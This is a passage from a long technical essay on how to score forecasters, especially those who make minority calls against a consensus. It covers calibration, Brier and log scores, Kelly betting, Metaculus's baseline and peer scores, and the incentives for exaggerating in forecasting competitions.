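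Suppose a company can take a precaution that costs £10,000 and completely prevents a loss of £50,000. If it acts on a false alarm, it wastes £10,000. If it acts on a hit, it saves £40,000, which is the loss it avoided minus the cost of the precaution. Acting on a call is worthwhile on average if the expected saving is greater than the expected waste. With a hit rate of $h$, this means:

$$40{,}000h > 10{,}000(1-h)$$

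The condition holds whenever $h$ is above 20%. More generally, if the precaution costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$, the hit rate must be higher than $C/L$. The selective forecaster's hit rate of 40% is twice the 20% threshold. Acting on all 20 calls saves £320,000 on the eight hits and wastes £120,000 on the 12 false alarms, for a net gain of £200,000. The constant alarmist's hit rate of 10% is below the threshold.

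The best policy changes with the cost of the precaution. This table gives the company's total cost over the 100 questions, including the losses it fails to prevent:

| Cost of precaution | Hit rate needed | Never act | Act on the selective forecaster's calls | Act every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 2% | £500,000 | £120,000 | £100,000 |
| £10,000 | 20% | £500,000 | £300,000 | £1,000,000 |
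| £30,000 | 60% | £500,000 | £700,000 | £3,000,000 |

At £1,000 the company should take the precaution every time, because events follow 2.5% of the selective forecaster's silences, more than the 2% needed to justify the cost. At £30,000 the company should ignore the calls, even though the forecaster is just as skilful as before. Stephenson also distinguishes skill from value, noting that good forecasts can be worthless to a particular user. Nichols added that a forecast's value depends on what people would have done without it. A company that already takes the £1,000 precaution every time gains nothing from the selective forecaster's calls.

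A forecaster's early false alarms can also reduce the value of a later hit. In the story of the boy who cried wolf, which Stephenson uses as an illustration, the villagers stop believing the boy and so ignore him when a wolf arrives. This effect is hard to quantify, but it is a reason to want a hit rate somewhat above $C/L$.

### The same counts at different levels of confidence

Every measure in this section gives the selective and the overconfident forecaster the same score, because the table records that they made a call but not whether they gave it a probability of 40% or 90%.

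The difference can be expensive for anyone who takes the stated probabilities at face value. When the precaution costs £30,000, it is worth taking only if the chance of the event is above 60%. A company that believes the selective forecaster's 40% does nothing and loses £500,000 over the 100 questions. A company that believes the overconfident forecaster's 90% takes the precaution on all 20 calls, at a total cost of £700,000. It could have avoided the extra £200,000 by using the forecaster's past hit rate instead of the stated 90%, but a new forecaster has no past hit rate.

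Raising the margin for a minority call doesn't help. With a margin of 40 percentage points instead of 20, the selective forecaster would have no minority calls, because 40% is only 30 points above the consensus. The overconfident forecaster would still have 20 calls, so the stricter rule would remove the better forecaster from the comparison. To tell the two forecasters apart, a scorer needs a measure that uses the stated probabilities, such as the Brier score or the log score.

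## Scoring stated confidence

The simplest way to check stated probabilities is to group a forecaster's predictions by probability and count how many in each group came true. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Pundits can be far from calibrated. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes figures from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave 65% to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time.

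A reliability table sets the stated probabilities beside the observed frequencies. This is the one for the worked example:

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% | None |
| Selective forecaster | 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% | None |
| Selective forecaster | 2.5% | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | None |
| Overconfident forecaster | 90% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 50 points too high |
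| Overconfident forecaster | 2.5% | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | None |
| Constant alarmist | 90% | 100 | 10 | 10% | 80 points too high |

The consensus is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't identify which ten events will happen. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a more extreme example, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between a 100% and a 0% chance of rain and is always right, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

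Forecasters seldom repeat exactly the same probability, so a scorer has to group nearby ones into bins. MacKay illustrates this with five bins, each 20 percentage points wide. Wide bins can hide mistakes. If someone's 21% forecasts come true 39% of the time and an equal number of 39% forecasts come true 21% of the time, the bin as a whole looks well calibrated. Narrow bins avoid this but contain fewer forecasts, and most people make too few minority calls to fill them.

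### How little a small bin can show

One correct call provides almost no evidence about calibration. The observed frequency in a bin with one forecast is either 0% or 100%, so it can't match any stated probability in between. A hit is also 2.25 times as likely when the true chance is 90% as when it is 40%, so a single success slightly favours the more confident forecaster, whether or not the confidence was justified.

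The uncertainty is still wide with five forecasts, or even 20. The last column of this table gives the underlying success rates that are compatible with each record, using the standard exact 95% interval for independent forecasts:

| Record | Observed frequency | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hit from 1 call | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 2 hits from 5 calls | 40% | 5% to 85% |
| 8 hits from 20 calls | 40% | 19% to 64% |

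The selective forecaster's eight hits from 20 therefore fit a stated probability of 40%, but they would also fit 25% or 55%. They don't fit 90%, because the probability of eight hits or fewer would then be below one in ten million. A scorer can detect gross overconfidence quickly, but detecting small errors can take years. If the calls all depend on the same event, such as one housing slump, a scorer can learn even less from them than these intervals suggest.

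A scorer also shouldn't expect the hit rate to match the stated confidence exactly. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) points out that a truthful forecaster can fail a strict calibration test by chance. Someone who makes 20 independent calls, each with a true chance of 40%, will get exactly eight hits only 18% of the time. Anything from four to 12 hits would be unremarkable.

### The Brier score and honesty

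The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. A forecaster who gives every question 50% scores 0.25.

On the 20 minority calls, the selective forecaster receives a penalty of 0.36 for each of the eight hits and 0.16 for each of the 12 false alarms, an average of 0.24. The overconfident forecaster's penalty is only 0.01 for each hit but 0.81 for each false alarm, an average of 0.49. After just one successful call, the overconfident forecaster would look far better.

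The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. For the Brier score, this takes one line of algebra to prove. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ but states $q$. The score will be $(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $q^2$ if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects:

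$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The forecaster can't change $p(1-p)$ by choosing a different $q$. The other term is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is 40% has an expected score of 0.24 if they state 40% and 0.49 if they state 90%.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the scorer used the plain difference instead of its square, someone who believed 40% would expect a score of $0.4 + 0.2q$. That is lowest when $q$ is zero, so they would do best to state 0%. In the worked example, a person who gave 0% to all 100 questions would score 0.10 under this rule, better than the selective forecaster's 0.135.

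Even a proper score can fail to encourage honest forecasts if the prize doesn't rise in proportion to it. MacKay describes football prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at the University of York. When only the winner gets a prize, someone in second place near the end has a reason to overstate their confidence and hope for a lucky result, while the leader has a reason to understate theirs. MacKay was ahead in 2010 with a few games left, so he made his last forecasts more cautious than his calculations suggested. He recommends collecting all the forecasts in advance.

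Public commentators probably face a similar temptation. One spectacular hit can make a reputation, and few readers will calculate a Brier score, so a commentator who privately puts the chance of an event at 40% may do better by saying 90%. The score can reveal this exaggeration afterwards, but it won't discourage it unless the commentator cares about the score.

### Splitting the Brier score into its parts

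The algebra used to prove propriety also splits a Brier score into two parts. In a bin where the forecaster states $q_k$ and the events happen with frequency $f_k$, the average score is $f_k(1-f_k) + (q_k-f_k)^2$. The first term measures how mixed the outcomes are, and it is zero if all or none of the events happened. The second term is the bin's miscalibration.

If the forecaster is good at separating likely events from unlikely ones, the outcomes within each bin will be less mixed than the outcomes overall. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the size of this reduction from a standard rule about variances. Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who later wrote the history of Finley's tornado forecasts, published the full result in 1973:

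$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{f(1-f)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k (f_k - f)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k (q_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $N_k$ is the number in bin $k$, and $f$ is the frequency of the event across all questions. The formula is exact if all the forecasts in a bin have the same stated probability. Murphy called discrimination "resolution" and miscalibration "reliability", which is confusing because a high "reliability" is bad. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) also uses the clearer names.

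In the worked example, one event in ten happens, so uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for everyone. The selective forecaster has 20 questions with a frequency of 40%, which is 30 points above the base rate, and 80 with a frequency of 2.5%, which is 7.5 points below it. Discrimination is therefore:

$$0.2 \times 0.3^2 + 0.8 \times 0.075^2 = 0.0225$$

The overconfident forecaster sorted the questions the same way and so has the same discrimination. But a fifth of that forecaster's probabilities were 50 points too high, which adds 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05. The constant alarmist was 80 points too high on every question, which adds 0.64.

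| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective forecaster | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0675 |
| Consensus | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Overconfident forecaster | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.05 | 0.1175 |
| Constant alarmist | 0.09 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The selective and the overconfident forecaster made the same calls and had the same hits, but because their stated confidence differed, the selective one scored better than the consensus and the overconfident one scored worse. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that the uncertainty term is the score of someone who gives the base rate every time, so a forecast is useful only if its discrimination is larger than its miscalibration. A forecaster who picked the same 20 questions, and gave the other 80 the same 2.5%, could have given the 20 any probability between about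 7% and 73% and still beaten the consensus.

A reader can also correct miscalibration. Foster and Hart suggest replacing each stated probability with the share of that forecaster's earlier predictions at the same probability that came true. Reading the overconfident forecaster's "90%" as 40% gives the selective forecaster's predictions, with a Brier score of 0.0675. The same correction turns the constant alarmist's "90%" into 10%, which is the consensus. An overconfident forecaster may therefore be well worth listening to if their record is long enough to work out the correction, but no correction can extract information the forecaster never had.

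High discrimination can occasionally mislead, because the formula ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong, yet gets the highest possible discrimination. In the worked example, that forecaster would have a discrimination of 0.09, a miscalibration of 1 and a Brier score of 1. Such forecasts would be extremely useful to anyone who reversed them, but it's important to check the reliability table before praising a forecaster for high discrimination.

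Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. Someone who always forecasts the base rate scores 0.09 when one event in ten happens and 0.25 when half do. Dividing by the uncertainty term removes this difference, but MacKay notes that it also changes the penalty for a given error. He concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across tournaments with different event frequencies.

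### The log score

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If a forecaster gives an event 40%, the score is ln 0.4 = −0.92 if it happens and ln 0.6 = −0.51 if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0. This rule is also proper, and in the worked example it puts the forecasters in the same order:

| Forecaster | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Selective forecaster | −0.228 |
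| Consensus | −0.325 |
| Overconfident forecaster | −0.378 |
| Constant alarmist | −2.083 |

The "bit" of credit in the Olympiad bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky was a difference in log scores, using base-2 instead of natural logarithms.

The two rules treat extreme probabilities differently. Suppose the overconfident forecaster had given the 20 calls 99% instead of 90%. The Brier score would rise only from 0.1175 to 0.137, while the log score would fall from −0.378 to −0.647. At 100%, the Brier score would be 0.1395, but the log score would be minus infinity because the forecaster had ruled out something that happened, and no later success could raise it. For small errors in a stated probability, the Brier penalty depends only on the size of the error. The log penalty also depends on the probability itself, and an error of the same size is penalized about 25 times as much near 1% as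 near 50%.

The log score's harshness is appropriate when someone will act on the probabilities and false certainty would be dangerous. A gambler who stakes everything on a supposed certainty and loses has nothing left to bet, and MacKay shows that the log score measures the growth of a gambler's money under the best long-run betting strategy. When the York tournament switched to log scores, some players still claimed certainty near the end, were wrong, and finished with scores of minus infinity.

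The log score is also useful for rare disasters. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a chance of one in a thousand and another gives it one in a million, their Brier scores will be almost identical even if it happens. Their log scores would then be −6.9 and −13.8. MacKay describes another rule for earthquake forecasters, in which a forecaster who states $q$ scores $1-q$ every time, plus the logarithm of $q$ if there is an earthquake. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the first term by about 0.1, but reduces the penalty if there is an earthquake from 13.8 to 2.3.

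The log score is too severe for most public commentators. A columnist who writes that there is "no chance" of a recession probably doesn't mean a probability of exactly zero, and one figure of speech shouldn't decide the score for a whole career. A scorer can avoid this by treating everything below 1% as 1% and everything above 99% as 99%, as long as they set the limits in advance. Forecasters gain nothing by misstating their confidence under this rule, although it gives 1% and one in a million the same score.

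The choice of score can also change which forecaster ranks higher. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that a forecasting method that becomes calibrated under the Brier score also does so under every proper score with bounded penalties. This excludes the log score, whose penalties are unbounded. But which of two perfectly calibrated forecasters ranks higher on discrimination can depend on the proper score used. A scorer should therefore choose the main score before seeing the results, and it seems sensible to report a second one as well.

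### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Calibration has a theoretical weakness as a test of knowledge. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that someone who knows nothing about the weather can still make calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does, as long as they choose some of their forecasts at random.

The proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the weather. If the opponent could predict every forecast, he could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, and the forecaster would never be calibrated. Choosing forecasts partly at random prevents this. A forecaster who knew the opponent's plan, including the odds of any random choices, could state the chance of rain each day, rounded to the nearest percentage point, and would end up close to calibrated. The minimax theorem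 from game theory implies that some random strategy works about as well against every opponent, even if the forecaster doesn't know the plan.

Stricter tests, such as checking calibration separately on odd and even days or on days after rain, don't solve the problem. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that if a test never rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it, whatever the outcomes. Eran Shmaya extended the result to a very broad class of tests that can run forever.

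*A nonmanipulable test* (2009) describes a test that an ignorant forecaster can't pass in this way. But as Foster and Vohra explain in their survey, the test relies on what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently, which no archive of newspaper columns contains.

Probably no pundit uses these strategies. They need a long run of forecasts, and the survey describes a simple test that an ignorant forecaster could probably pass only with an enormous amount of computation. A much easier trick is to add questions with obvious answers. The overconfident forecaster got eight hits from 20 calls at 90%. If that person also gave 90% to 100 things that were certain to happen, they would have 108 successes out of 120, exactly 90%. Checking calibration on the minority calls alone defeats the trick, because the consensus on a near-certainty is close to 100% and a forecast of 90%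 doesn't differ from it by enough to count as a minority call.

### Why comparing two forecasters is harder to game

The impossibility results apply to a forecaster tested alone. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) proved that when one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. An ignorant forecaster tested alone only has to make forecasts that events don't contradict, but one tested against an informed rival also has to give those events as much probability as the rival did.

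The test works like a running comparison of reputations. After each question, the scorer divides the probability that one expert gave to the outcome by the probability that the other gave to it, and multiplies the results together. For the selective and the overconfident forecaster, the 80 other questions cancel out because they gave them the same probabilities. On the 20 calls, each hit multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.9 and each false alarm by 0.6/0.1:

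$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.9}\right)^{8} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.1}\right)^{12} \approx 3.3 \text{ million}$$

If the questions are independent, the outcomes are about 3.3 million times as likely under the selective forecaster's probabilities as under the overconfident forecaster's. The difference between their total log scores is the logarithm of this ratio.

According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), either the test finds the informed expert, or the uninformed expert's forecasts were close to the informed one's. In the second case, the test may not separate them, but a listener loses little by trusting the wrong one.

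In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) proposed checking each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts that the others made. In the worked example, the consensus gave every question a 10% probability, which matches the share of events that happened across all 100 questions. But 40% of the events happened among the 20 questions that the selective forecaster picked, and only 2.5% among the other 80, so the consensus is badly calibrated on both groups. The selective forecaster's probabilities remain correct after the same check, because the consensus forecast is the same for every question and so doesn't divide the questions any further.

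However, a comparison can't show that the winner knows much. The guarantee from Al-Najjar and Weinstein assumes that one of the two experts is informed. Foster and Vohra report a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that, when neither is informed, the forecasters can independently produce false forecasts and still pass a test meant to identify someone who knows the truth. Beating a weak rival is therefore poor evidence of knowledge, and the scorer needs to choose an opponent who is hard to beat.

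## Scoring against the consensus

The consensus is the natural benchmark for a forecaster who makes minority calls, because it is usually hard to beat and a listener would have relied on it if the forecaster had said nothing. The relative score, or lead, is the forecaster's score minus the consensus's score on the same question on the same day.

Comparing the forecaster with the consensus on the same questions removes most of the effect of difficulty. The selective forecaster's average log score of −0.228 would be excellent for predicting coin tosses but very poor for predicting whether the sun will rise. The consensus averaged −0.325 on the same 100 questions, so the selective forecaster's average lead is 0.097 per question.

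The date of the consensus used for comparison matters because news moves the consensus. A forecaster who said 60% in January, when the consensus was 10%, would get no credit if compared with a June consensus of 60%.

With the log score, the lead on one question is:

$$\text{lead} = \ln p - \ln c = \ln\frac{p}{c}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and $c$ is the consensus probability of the same outcome. A forecaster who gives an event a 40% chance when the consensus is 10% gains ln 4 = 1.39 if it happens and loses 0.41 if it doesn't.

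Because the lead depends on a ratio of probabilities, it can be large even when forecasts of an unlikely event differ by less than 20 points. Yudkowsky's 16% for an Olympiad gold medal put him 1.94 ahead of the superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%. The commenter who said 30% finished 2.57 ahead of the superforecasters but 0.66 behind the Manifold price of 58%, so the result still depends on which consensus is used.

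### What the lead is worth to a gambler

A Kelly bettor stakes the share of the bankroll that maximises the expected logarithm of the bankroll after the bet. The method is named after J. L. Kelly, who worked it out at Bell Labs in the 1950s, though MacKay traces it back to Bernoulli. In MacKay's example, someone offers even money on a coin without knowing that it is biased. A bettor who knows that it lands heads with probability $p$ should stake $2p-1$ of the bankroll on heads, which is 20% if $p$ is 60%.

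Now suppose the consensus takes bets at its own odds. At 10%, a £1 bet on the event wins £9. The Kelly stake is $(p-c)/(1-c)$, where $p$ and $c$ are now the probabilities of the event itself, so someone who believes 40% stakes a third of the bank. If the event happens, the winnings are three times the bank, which therefore quadruples. If it doesn't, the bank shrinks to two-thirds. These multiples are 0.4/0.1 and 0.6/0.9, the forecaster's probability for the outcome divided by the consensus's. Over many questions the multiples compound while their logarithms, the leads, add up:

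$$\text{final bank} = \text{starting bank} \times e^{\text{total lead}}$$

In the worked example, this gives:

| Questions | Selective forecaster's lead | Effect on bank | Overconfident forecaster's lead | Effect on bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minority calls | +6.2 | Multiplied by 505 | −8.8 | Divided by 6,561 |
| Other 80 | +3.5 | Multiplied by 32 | +3.5 | Multiplied by 32 |
| All 100 | +9.7 | Multiplied by about 16,000 | −5.3 | Loses about 99.5% |

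More than a third of the selective forecaster's lead comes from the 80 questions without a minority call. A forecast of 2.5% against a consensus of 10% gains only 0.08 each time the event doesn't happen, but that was the outcome 78 times. A scorer who looks only at the minority calls will miss this gain. The constant alarmist trails by 176 and would have lost almost everything after a handful of questions.

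Nobody would really have turned £100 into £1.6 million this way. The calculation assumes that the bettor can stake any amount, on either side, at exactly the consensus probabilities and without fees. It also assumes that the bettor stakes the full Kelly amount every time and settles each bet before placing the next. In a real market, large bets would move the price, and a panel of experts doesn't take bets at all.

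The assumption of full stakes matters most for the overconfident forecaster. MacKay notes that Kelly betting is risky for anyone who overestimates their advantage, and that gamblers commonly stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Someone who followed the overconfident forecaster with half stakes would have multiplied their bank by about 3,200 instead of losing nearly all of it. Staking half is equivalent to averaging the forecaster's probability with the consensus probability, which turns the 90% into a more sensible 50%.

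### Metaculus's baseline and peer scores

Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts world events, uses two scores based on the logarithm. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the baseline score as a comparison with chance, which for a yes/no question means 50%. The formula is:

$$\text{baseline} = 100 \times (\log_2 p + 1)$$

The baseline score is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect one. It is a poor test of minority calls about rare events, because 50% is easy to beat. In the worked example, the overconfident forecaster averages 45, which is worse than the consensus average of 53 but far above the average of 13 that Metaculus reported across its resolved yes/no questions. The baseline score can also make a successful minority call look bad. Someone who gives an event 40% when everyone else gives it 10% scores −32 if it happens.

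The peer score compares each forecaster with everyone else who answered the question. Metaculus gives the formula as:

$$\text{peer} = 100 \times \left(\ln p - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the $i$-th of the $N$ other forecasters gave to what happened. The peer scores on a question always add up to zero. Metaculus only accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, so a peer score on a yes/no question is always between −691 and 691 points.

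A positive peer score shows that someone did better than the average participant, but not that they beat the consensus. Metaculus's consensus, the community prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It usually has a positive peer score because it is less noisy than individual forecasts. Simple averages also tend to beat the average participant. Suppose half a group gives an event 10% and the other half gives it 40%. Someone who knows nothing about the question and enters the average, 25%, will beat the group's average Brier score by 0.0225 whether or not the event happens.

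Metaculus used to have a relative score that compared each forecaster with the median of the others. From late 2023 it used the peer score instead, explaining that most people had negative relative scores, which many found demoralising. That is a fair reason for a website that needs volunteers, but the old score's comparison with the median is more relevant for judging a minority caller.

### Standardised scores and contribution to the crowd

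A scorer can also standardise the scores on each question by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. This stops a few volatile questions from dominating the total, but it can score minority calls very unfairly.

Suppose nine people give an event a 10% chance and a tenth person gives it 40%. The tenth person's Brier score will be three standard deviations better than average if the event happens and three worse if it doesn't. The same would be true if they had said 11% or 90%, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between their forecast and the others'. A selective forecaster and an overconfident one would therefore get identical marks. The tenth person also has a reason to lie. If they believe 40%, they think the event probably won't happen, so they can expect a better mark for saying 9%.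 The problem is milder in real crowds, where the other nine people disagree among themselves.

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, proposed measuring how much worse the crowd's forecast becomes when one person is removed. They average everyone's probabilities and score the average from 0 to 100, which for a yes/no question means 100 minus 100 times the squared error. They then recalculate the score without that person. The person's contribution is the average drop in score across the questions they answered.

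In the group of ten, the average forecast is 13% with the dissenter and 10% without. If the event happens, the crowd scores 24.3 instead of 19, so the dissenter contributes 5.3. If it doesn't, the dissenter contributes −0.7. People who agree with the crowd contribute almost nothing, so the measure identifies those who do well when the majority is wrong.

Budescu and Chen tested this method on 1,233 volunteers who forecast current events on a website. Averages weighted by past contribution beat both a simple average and averages weighted by forecasters' own past scores. Budescu and Chen found similar results with economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank over 13 years. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a geopolitical tournament.

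Contribution is a good way to decide whom to include in a crowd, but it doesn't reliably measure whether someone's probabilities are right. In the worked example, if each forecaster joined nine people who always said 10%, the selective forecaster would contribute an average of 1.7 points on the 20 minority calls and the overconfident forecaster 4.2. The best average for those questions is 40%, and a lone dissenter can't raise the average that far even by saying 100%, so exaggeration helps the crowd. Slides from the Good Judgment Project, which ran large forecasting tournaments, describe the weighting method as robust to dishonest forecasters. That presumably refers to the crowd's accuracy, since dissenters can raise their own contribution by overstating their confidence.

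### Skipped questions and copied calls

The scores also differ in how they treat a caller whom others copy. This table again uses the group of ten, in which one person forecasts 40%, nine forecast 10%, and the event happens. In the third column, four of the nine have switched to 40%.

| Score | Caller's score if nobody copies | If four people copy | Effect of skipping a question |
|---|---|---|---|
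| Lead over the consensus on the day of the call | +1.39 | +1.39 | Adds zero to the total |
| Baseline score | −32 | −32 | Adds zero to the total |
| Peer score | +139 | +77 | Adds zero to a tournament total |
| Standardised score | +3 | +1 | Leaves the average unchanged |
| Contribution | +5.3 | +2.5 | Leaves the average unchanged |

Three of the five scores penalise the caller for persuading people. If everyone switched to 40%, all three would fall to zero, even though the caller had improved the group's forecast. Budescu and Chen used only each person's last forecast, so someone who copied the call just before the deadline would get the same contribution score as the person who made it.

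Metaculus reduces this problem by averaging scores over the life of a question and counting zero for the time before a person's first forecast. If the four people copy the caller halfway through, the caller's peer score is 108 and each copier's is 31. Metaculus also offers a "spot" score, which counts only the forecasts standing at one moment. This is close to what is needed for scoring public commentators, because a columnist who made a good call in January shouldn't lose credit for not repeating it every week.

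Average scores encourage people to skip questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that someone with an average Brier score of $p(1-p)$ should avoid any question whose probability lies between $p$ and $1-p$, even if they know that probability exactly. The selective forecaster's score of 0.0675 corresponds to a $p$ of about 7%, so the range to avoid runs from about 7% to 93%. All 20 minority calls fall in that range, and dropping them would improve the score to 0.024.

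An average lead has the opposite fault in this case, because it rewards skipping questions. The selective forecaster gains about 0.31 per minority call but only 0.04 on each of the other 80 questions, so dropping those 80 would raise the average. A total lead removes this incentive, because every question on which the forecaster expects to beat the consensus adds to the expected total. Counting a skipped question as zero amounts to assuming that the forecaster would have given the consensus forecast, which is how Metaculus explained the rule in its older tournaments.

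Total scores favour people with time to answer every question, so Metaculus also ranks users by their average peer score. When it tried a simple average, the leaders were people who had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and everyone at the top had answered between 30 and 40. The current rule, in Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, divides a user's total by the number of questions answered, weighted by how long each forecast stood, or by 30 if that is larger. A user with one lucky call worth 139 points therefore averages 4.6. If everybody else gave the consensus forecast, the selective forecaster would average 9.7 over all 100 questions.

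### Why forecasters exaggerate

A proper score rewards honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score, but many want to come first. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) notes that giving the prize to the highest total is still the most popular way to choose a winner. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) describes a model from Lichtendahl and Winkler's *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), in which two forecasters predict one event and each cares partly about a proper score and partly about beating the other. In that model, the forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe.

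In the worked example, the temptation shrinks as the number of questions grows. Suppose the selective and the overconfident forecaster compete only on events with a true chance of 40%. The overconfident forecaster wins 40% of the time with one question, 9% with five, and less than 1% with 20. The results are the same for the Brier score and the log score.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated larger contests. In one, a forecaster who knew the true distributions competed against 30 others on five questions, with prizes for the top three. The forecaster won a prize 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time after deliberately distorting two of the five. In another simulation, with ten yes/no questions, they counted who reached the top five. Skilled forecasters did best if they took their answer closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. Equally skilled forecasters who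 answered honestly did worse than people with little skill who got lucky.

A contest can also reward caution. MacKay noticed that the cautious forecasts he had used to protect his lead in the York tournament were almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities. The runner-up, his head of department, had been submitting the bookmakers' probabilities all along. MacKay won by 0.002 in average Brier score. Scored relative to the bookmakers, he would have had a lead of 0.002 and the runner-up a lead of zero, which better describes what each had added.

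For public commentators, the reputation gained from a spectacular hit works much like a prize. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) and Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied how such rewards for standing out can affect professional forecasts. Analysts also have a reason to stay close to the consensus, because they are less likely to lose their jobs for being wrong with everyone else than for being wrong alone. A forecaster's distance from the consensus may therefore partly depend on who pays them.

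### Repairing the incentives

Sempere and Lawsen suggest replacing the top prizes with a lottery in which a better score earns more tickets. If the number of tickets rises too slowly with the score, forecasters have little reason to work hard, and if it rises too steeply, they will gamble again. Metaculus now divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score, and pays nothing for a negative total. Metaculus considers this method essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. In a short tournament, squaring still rewards some risk, because an even chance of 0 or 20 points earns twice as much on average as a guaranteed 10.

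Money isn't the only reward, and forecasters can choose which results to advertise. Sempere and Lawsen therefore suggest keeping winners anonymous, but this doesn't work for newspaper columnists. They also propose fixing the set of questions and entering the consensus forecast wherever someone gave no answer, which is easier to apply to public figures. A commentator then gains nothing by choosing which contests to mention.

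Copying is harder to prevent. Sempere and Lawsen report that a new user could probably have reached Metaculus's top 100 within a few months by entering the community median on every question. People who copy the median rarely update their forecasts, which slows the consensus down and makes it easier to beat. If the consensus is an average, and it is only at 25% because half the group hasn't reacted to a good 40% call, the next person to copy that call gets a lead of 0.47 without doing any research. Metaculus hides the community prediction at the start of many tournament questions, so people have to make their early forecasts without it.

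A forecaster who wants a lead over the consensus also has a reason to withhold information from other forecasters. Eight of Metaculus's top ten forecasters left comments on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered, and one said they had begun commenting less after realising that sharing didn't help them. A forecaster could even mislead the crowd. In 2017 a dubious poll showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow, and the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before partly recovering. Anyone who forecast 78% when the price was 63 cents would have gained a lead of 0.21 if she won. To discourage secrecy, Sempere and Lawsen propose rewarding either a group for its joint accuracy or each person for improving the group's forecast as well as their own.

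Their most surprising finding concerns Good Judgment Open, a public site that supplies some of the superforecasters. It averaged Brier scores over the time a question was open, but if the event happened early, the question closed and the few days before it received full weight. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves to no. A high forecast in those two weeks counts in full if the event happens, but for only 2/52 of the score if it doesn't. The forecaster's expected penalty for stating $q$ at the start, and 0% afterwards, is:

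$$0.1(1-q)^2 + 0.9 \times \frac{2}{52}\,q^2$$

This is lowest when $q$ is 74%, so the rule rewards a forecaster who believes 10% for reporting a much higher probability. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew about the flaw and had raised it during the US government tournament in which it first competed, but the other participants voted to keep the rule. The superforecasters' own platform uses a proper scoring rule.

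The remedy is to fix each day's weight in advance, so that an early event doesn't increase the weight of the days before it. Metaculus does this by scoring the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero. It also keeps questions that resolve early in the same group as those still open. Its *Medals FAQ* gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with an even chance of resolving to yes in the first week and otherwise resolving to no at the end. A forecaster who gives all ten 99% will look excellent after a week, with about five successes and no failures, because the other questions won't resolve to no until the five years are up.

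## Scoring calls that were early or late

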